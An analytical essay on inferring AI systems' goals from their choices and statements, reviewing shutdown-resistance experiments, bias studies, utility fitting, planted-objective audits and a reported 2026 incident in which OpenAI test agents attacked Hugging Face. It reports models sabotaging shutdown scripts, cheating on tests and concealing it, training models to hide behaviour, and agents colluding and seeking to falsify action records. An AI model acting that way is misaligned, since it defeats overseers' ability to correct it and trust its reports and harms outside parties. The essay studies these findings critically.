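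More careful instructions might reduce the uncertainty. METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may have come from models thinking the task was to "make the tests pass". METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, based partly on incidents that OpenAI described to it. If a model hides how it got a result, unclear rules are a less convincing explanation for its cheating. One could test whether a model misunderstands the rules by stating the forbidden methods explicitly and asking it before each attempt whether a particular shortcut is allowed, since a model that answers correctly and cheats anyway has not misunderstood the rule.

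### Why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025, experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, led to a dispute about instructions. The researchers gave models a series of simple problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. In Palisade's first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

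The models in those runs had been given a task but had not been told to let the shutdown happen, so continuing was arguably what the prompt asked for. Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged the script. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that sometimes subverted the mechanism. Compliance depended on the instruction's strength, clarity and position. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

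Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models faced two conflicting instructions and had picked the wrong one. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they report reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and finding that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

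Palisade had tried a similar change. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one of Palisade's prompts told models to allow shutdown even if they had not finished, and gave this instruction priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but o3 and Grok 4 still sabotaged the script, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 percent. Palisade's researchers concluded that ambiguity could not be the whole explanation.

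These findings are compatible because they concern different models. Ambiguity explains Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour well but Grok 4's poorly. Even for Gemini, compliance after a clearer instruction does not prove that ambiguity was the only cause, because a clearer instruction is also a stronger one. In the discussion under *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* on LessWrong, one commenter suggests that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals, but doesn't give this enough weight to override an explicit order. Another replies that a narrower motive is enough to explain the results, namely that the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from doing the particular task it was given.

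Changing when the shutdown happens would help to separate these explanations.

| Why the model resists | Told that shutdown takes priority | Shut down after the last problem |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks the task is the more important instruction | Complies | Complies |
| It gives finishing the task more weight than it was told to | May resist | Complies |
| It gives weight to staying in operation | May resist | May resist |

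If a model still disables the script when it has no problems left to finish, a drive to complete the task can't explain it. If it complies, the resistance probably had more to do with the unfinished problems than with survival.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the larger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. It suggests that, apart from one model, most of Schlatter and colleagues' results for the other twelve are better read as evidence against widespread resistance. This is a fair caution about how common resistance is, but we still need to explain why a model would resist a clear order in most of its runs.

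Later evidence suggests that the wording of the prompt often affects a model's behaviour. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once it removed language stressing the goal's importance. The team said companies almost never use such language. A prompt that makes the goal clear to researchers may therefore also create the behaviour they are studying.

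The same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. One of the researchers, Song, said that their prompts did not stress the importance of the task. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. Smith's privacy condition guards against motives like this in people. When researchers let one AI system affect another, something besides the assigned task may influence the first system's behaviour.

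### Cognitive biases in language models

Researchers have also given language models the puzzles that psychologists use to study human error. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) noted that psychologists have documented more than 180 biases in people, and claimed to find such biases in language models. In *Cognitive bias in large language models* (PhilArchive), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that several such claims are weaker than they look. He counts a model's behaviour as biased if the same behaviour would be biased in a person. He thinks an argument showing that people are reasonable to give a certain answer should usually excuse a model that gives the same answer.

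One of Thorstad's cases is Wason's card puzzle. Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that Chinchilla, an earlier language model, chose the logical cards no more than about half the time in any version of the task, and at most a fifth of the time in many versions. Like people, it often picked the card that cannot disprove the rule. Thorstad defends this choice as Oaksford and Chater did for people, by arguing that the card can still be informative. He adds that a language model may be better equipped than a person to calculate probabilities, and that Chinchilla's answers became much more logical after five rounds of training that rewarded logical answers. He takes this improvement as evidence that Chinchilla could understand the logical reading of the puzzle.

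The training result shows that Chinchilla could learn to give logical answers, but it may have learned the method during those five rounds rather than already having the ability. A model trained on human writing could also reproduce the popular answer without trying to learn anything about the cards. For a model, imitation is at least as plausible an explanation as a wish for information. If the model was imitating, its answer was neither a good choice for its own purposes nor a failed attempt at logic.

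Thorstad is more convincing about a study of *availability bias*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, including "negative", meaning no interaction. In the dataset, 85.2 percent of the examples were negative. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and assumed that an unbiased model would choose each category 20 percent of the time. When trained on the full training set, the model chose "negative" 72 percent of the time, which they scored as a bias of 52 points.

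But if nearly all known pairs of drugs have no interaction, a sensible person who knew nothing about a new pair would also guess that it had none. The 20 percent standard also depends on how someone chose to divide the categories. Merging the four kinds of interaction into one would raise the supposedly unbiased rate for "negative" to 50 percent. Thorstad concludes that, if anything, the model relied too little on what it had learned. This fits the result for the full training set, where 72 percent is below 85.2 percent, but not the result for the version trained on only 100 examples, which chose "negative" nearly 98 percent of the time.

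His third case concerns anchoring. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt placed misleading code before programming problems to see whether it would influence the solutions of two code-writing models. Thorstad points out that the influence of a number or a piece of text is a bias only if one gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence. A house's asking price is reasonable evidence of its value, unlike the Sloan students' social security numbers. Code in a prompt falls between these. Programmers who paste in part of a solution usually want something like it, so a model that follows it may be trying to do what the user wants. If the prompt also states clearly what the code must do and gives examples, copying an error that contradicts them is much harder to defend.

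In a summary of an earlier version for Vanderbilt's Robert Penn Warren Center, Thorstad says he is willing to accept that some well-evidenced biases are real and undesirable.

Researchers can also test how a model's instructions affect its answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models a large set of economics and psychology experiments designed to study human biases, and found that prompting the models to be rational reduced the biases. A model that improves when told to be rational already had some ability to give the rational answer. It may at first have been responding to a different request, such as to reply as a typical person would.

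A model's answers to questions about preferences are harder to interpret than its answers to questions about facts. If a model misjudges a probability, researchers can calculate the error. But if it turns down a coin flip that would win $15 or lose $10, it gives up no money, because nobody was going to pay it. Its refusal might reflect an attitude to risk acquired in training, a guess about what a cautious user would want, or an imitation of people in similar experiments. No answer is a mistake unless the researchers state in the prompt whose money is at stake and what that person wants.

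## Inferring an AI system's goals from its choices and statements

Language models often face decisions that neither their instructions nor their developers' stated intentions settle, such as how much to spare a user's feelings. An observer who wants to predict these decisions has no assigned goal to start from, so he has to infer the model's goals from its choices and what it writes about itself.

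### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones. They presented each selected pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

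They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. They used a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome is worth more at that moment, so the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. The formula resembles noisy rationality, with a bell curve in place of the exponential.

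The formula fitted the choices of larger language models better, and those models also produced fewer cycles like the one among the three flats. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held out from the fitting.

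Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, but a consistent ranking is weak evidence for this. If a program always picked the outcome that comes first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly.

Some of their other results are harder to dismiss, because the alphabetical program would not produce them. In larger models, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly what one would expect from the utilities of the individual candidates. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more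 than 60 percent of the time. However, a model that imitated one sensible person's answers would also produce these results, whether or not it had goals of its own.

Imitation might also explain GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later. Its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, as people's often do. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model places considerable weight on the future, but the experiments without delay suggest that rough guesses can produce the same pattern.

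The researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N human lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The logarithm makes these ratios sensitive to small errors. If a is 1 for both countries, a tenfold ratio requires a gap of 2.3 between the curves, and half that gap gives a ratio of only about 3.

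Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. But its choices were also just text and had no greater consequences for the model than the denial did, so neither is clearly more trustworthy.

### Wording and order

Forced choices prevent a model from declining to choose, as it otherwise might. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way around training that teaches models to avoid value judgements. This is useful if the training only hides a preference. But a model may not rank lives in different countries at all, just as Joe in the cafeteria may not rank cake and fruit. In that case, forcing it to answer creates a ranking that an observer could mistake for one it already had.

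*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherent ranking Mazeika and colleagues found also persisted when the prompts used different phrasing, option labels or capitalisation, when unrelated text came first, and when the prompts were translated into seven languages.

The order of the options is a harder problem. Suppose one model chooses x every time x comes first and 20 percent of the time when it comes second, while another chooses x 60 percent of the time in either position. Averaged over both orders, each model chooses x 60 percent of the time, so the procedure assigns them the same utilities. It would also record a model that always answers "A" as indifferent between all outcomes. Averaging therefore relies on a normative assumption, which most people would accept, that position is a source of error and not part of the model's preferences.

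An observer who lists the possible answers in only one order can reach the wrong conclusion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how an agreement score changed with the mixture. In most cases, reversing the order of the answers reversed the direction of the change. One possible cause is that training made a model more inclined to pick answers near the top of the list. This would look like growing agreement if "agree" came first and growing disagreement if it came last. Order also affected the answers of other instruction-tuned models the researchers tested, so the researchers' own training was not the only cause of this sensitivity to order.

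These findings are compatible with the high accuracy of the fitted utilities, because Mazeika and colleagues cancelled out the effect of order before fitting them. But a user who asks for advice sees one answer to one wording of her question. The fitted utilities may describe the model's average response across many prompts well and still predict that answer poorly.

A single ranking inferred from a model's choices may also blend several different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one. In one task, models chose the funnier of two jokes, sometimes after being told to answer as a professional comedian. If a model ranks jokes differently as a comedian than as an ordinary assistant, the average of the two rankings may not match its choices in either role.

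### Weighing honesty against kindness

Another approach is to borrow a theory of how people make a particular kind of choice. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of polite speech that Erica Yoon and colleagues developed for people. In a typical scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks the speaker how it tasted. The speaker's real opinion is a rating from one to five stars, and she can choose among eight remarks (four descriptions and their negations).

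In the theory, she has three goals. She wants to convey her opinion, to make the listener feel good, and to seem like a person who strikes a certain balance between the two. Each remark has a value for each goal, and the total is

U = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation.

The speaker chooses among the remarks with noisy rationality. A remark's information value is the logarithm of the probability that a listener would infer the right number of stars from it. Its kindness value is the number of stars he would expect after hearing it.

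An example shows how the weights affect her choice. Suppose the cake deserves one star, and ignore self-presentation.

| Remark | Chance that the listener infers one star | Stars he expects | Total if information has weight 0.8 and kindness 0.2 | Total if both have weight 0.5 | Total if information has weight 0.2 and kindness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.06** | 0.49 | 0.92 |
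| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2.3 | −0.50 | **0.55** | 1.60 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.8 | −2.72 | 0.10 | **2.92** |

An observer can reverse this calculation to infer the speaker's goals from what she says. If she usually says "not amazing" about bad cakes, she probably gives substantial weight to being both informative and kind. Yoon and colleagues found that people trying to be both used indirect remarks of this sort more often.

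Murthy and colleagues applied most of the theory to language models unchanged. They assumed that the models have the same three goals, choose with the same kind of random error, and anticipate a listener who reasons about the speaker as a human listener would. They also assumed that each extra star is worth the same to the listener. They asked each model whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was, for instance, amazing, rather than assuming that the models understand the words as people do. They then estimated the weights.

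The estimates predicted new answers better than randomly chosen weights did, with an average squared error of 0.03 compared with 0.06. This is a weak test, since it doesn't compare the theory with one that assumes different goals. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better.

In a more useful test, the researchers changed the goal, telling models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or to do both. As in Fouraker and Siegel's experiments, behaviour changed in the expected directions. The estimates also moved further than they do for people given the same goals. This is good evidence that the method can detect a goal in the prompt, but weaker evidence about the models' default weights, which can't be checked against a known goal.

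The researchers also tracked the weights during training. They trained two open models, Qwen and Llama, on each of two preference datasets with each of two algorithms, for eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, produced a higher weight on information, while training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, produced a higher weight on kindness.

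But the starting model seemed to matter more than either the preferences or the algorithm. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout, and training on the same preferences did not make the two converge. If this holds more widely, a developer can't infer a model's priorities from the last set of preferences used to train it. The comparison may understate the effect of the later stages, though, because each was brief and one of the algorithms relied on a scoring model that had learned from parts of both sets.

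### What a model would want to be like

Researchers can also ask a language model, as they ask people, which of its preferences it endorses.

Mazeika and colleagues tested indirectly whether models endorse their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes, described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed, and had the model compare these futures with ordinary outcomes. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. This suggests endorsement only weakly, because the answers came from the same forced-choice method as the original preferences and have the same weaknesses. The researchers say the result does not indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

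*Investigating gaps between LLM psychology and desired psychology*, a work in progress, questions models more directly. It gave Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B a personality questionnaire three times, asking them to answer honestly as themselves, then as they would want their future selves to answer, and finally as an ideal AI assistant would. For the second set, the prompt told the models that developers would train them on their answers.

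Gemma described itself and its desired self in similar terms. Qwen's two descriptions differed a great deal, and its desired self was not always closer to the ideal assistant. For example, it was more anxious. The author then trained each model on its own preferred answers. Qwen moved part of the way towards its desired self, but the change disappeared when it reasoned before answering. Gemma moved inconsistently.

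The author calls these results tentative, partly because another language model had expanded the questionnaire from 200 items to 5,000. Some of the early questions, such as whether the model loves watching sunsets, made little sense for a text-only system. The three instructions also differ in more than the self they refer to, so the prospect of training may explain the gap between Qwen's answers. Self-descriptions are also easily changed. *Style over Story* (2025) cites work by Shu and colleagues in which irrelevant changes to the prompt altered models' scores on personality questionnaires.

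A model's considered judgement may not be a better guide to its preferences than its first answer. When Savage reconsidered his gambles, he applied a principle he already accepted, but a model's reasoning may instead strengthen whatever the prompt asks for. In the polite-speech experiments, models told to make someone feel good shifted their weights most sharply when they were given a small reasoning budget. When they had no stated goal, reasoning made them present themselves as more concerned with information. The result of reflection therefore depended on the prompt, so an observer could not treat it as the preference the model had all along.

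An experimenter could look for a more stable preference by showing a model its conflicting choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with people, and repeating this with different wordings, orders and arguments. If the model made the same choice each time, rather than one that depended on which argument came last, the experimenter would have some reason to treat it as a reflective preference. Even a stable answer might be one that developers had trained the model to give.

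### Planting an objective

Researchers can plant an objective in an AI system and see whether investigators recover it, which they cannot do with people. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

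A game like this needs skilled people, who can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models.

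The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool, which had another AI system write many opening passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well overall, although some helped with particular behaviours.

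In one case, the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, so the investigator tested how the model treated such users and discovered that it favoured them. In another case, the investigator had good evidence in the form of summaries describing a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as conversations went on, but mistook this for a tendency to please the user.

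Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest kind of model and 22.2 percent with the hardest. The scoring was generous, because a run counted as a success even if only one of the investigator's ten guesses was correct. Someone investigating a deployed model would not know which of the ten guesses to believe, or whether there was anything to find.

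The experiments also test self-reports against a known answer. Before they were trained not to confess, many models readily admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, so self-reports can be accurate. After that training, they rarely admitted it. The researchers also tried to make models more honest by altering their internal activity, but this often led models to confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

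It is unclear how far this applies to goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might leave fewer traces.

Most of the planted traits are also habits rather than goals. The researchers trained the model to flatter people, so they know that it does, but they do not know whether it seeks people's approval or just produces compliments. Even when researchers try to plant an objective, the model can learn a different one, as the agent trained to collect a coin learned to go right instead. Testing the model in situations where the intended objective and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour would give the investigators a more reliable answer to check their guesses against.

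### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to infer a motive that nobody had planted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

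The evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out what answer to submit, so stealing answers would have gained them little. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an improperly obtained answer. They hoped that records of other attempts, stored at Hugging Face, would show them how to get past this check.

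OpenAI's set-up included no such check. According to METR, the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would think the attack was useless for passing the test, and might conclude that they wanted access to Hugging Face for its own sake. As with Alice's walk past the doughnut shop, the goal an observer infers depends on what they assume the agents believe.

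Some agents ran experiments that would help the others but were likely to make them fail their own tests, so a wish to pass does not fully explain their behaviour. METR found that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought the research would be widely useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some of those who took the risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have thought they were giving up very little. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. However, METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

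The agents' written reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation would be, because they wrote it while deciding what to do. They also seem not to have expected the scorer to read it. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found no similar interest in disguising their reasoning. The reasoning is therefore less likely to be deliberately deceptive, though what a model writes before acting may still omit some causes of its action.

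There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. METR found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so METR could not test that model in a similar situation.

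### Whether goals can be measured at all

Some researchers doubt that evidence of this kind can establish an AI system's goals. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming by AI systems to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the earlier researchers attributed human traits to their animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Studies of scheming, they argued, risked repeating these mistakes. In a well-known case from the ape research, Herbert Terrace studied recordings of Nim, a chimpanzee he had trained, and concluded that many of Nim's signs imitated or responded to his teachers' prompts.

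This is a serious warning about vivid quotations from an agent's reasoning, and METR's account contains many of them. METR also counted how many agents took part and traced how their activity changed, so its conclusion doesn't rest on anecdotes alone. Researchers who plant objectives can also test their methods on systems whose training they control, which those who studied apes could not do.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a more general objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They argue that nobody can objectively measure how far a system is directed towards a goal, whether from its behaviour or its internal workings.

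The behavioural definition they criticise comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues, and it holds that a system pursues a goal to the extent that assuming it does so predicts its choices. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores highly for wanting cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and the measure can't distinguish a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. Even when there is cheese, it may be unclear whether the mouse wants that particular piece, any cheese or any food, and whether it wants to eat it now or keep it for later. With two mice, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which soon makes the calculation unmanageable.

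They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. A goal may also depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse may really be after cheese but represent it only as something yellow. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance.

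This experiment supports less than they claim, because it shows only that their classifiers could not find a common code for a task in the raw weights of many separate networks. Mazeika and colleagues tried the easier problem of predicting one model's fitted utilities from that model's internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. But those utilities were fitted to the model's choices, so the result doesn't establish that they are its goals.

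The problem of describing goals precisely is harder to avoid, but experiments can reduce it. A researcher can put cheese and bread in the same maze, much as Langosco and colleagues made their agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Each test rules out some descriptions of the goal but leaves others. People's goals are no more precise. The Sloan students, for example, could want chocolate without having decided how dark it should be.

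Defenders of these measures can accept that goals are hard to define and still find the measures useful. Everitt and colleagues, for example, estimate what a model can do before judging how hard it tried, which Rajcic and Søgaard agree could deal with some of the cases they raise. Rajcic and Søgaard ask researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures and to treat a score as information about how well a particular description fits a system, but they do not call the measures misguided. Their advice is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, under which many descriptions fit the same behaviour equally well.

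Their own proposal is to place AI systems in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without trying to identify goals. This may be enough to decide whether a system is safe in situations like the simulated ones. But they concede that people's uses of AI systems will change, and simulations may not cover the new ones. An inferred goal is useful because it can be used to predict behaviour in untried situations. If METR is right about the July attack, for instance, agents who knew that the scorer checked only their answers should have submitted them and left Hugging Face alone.
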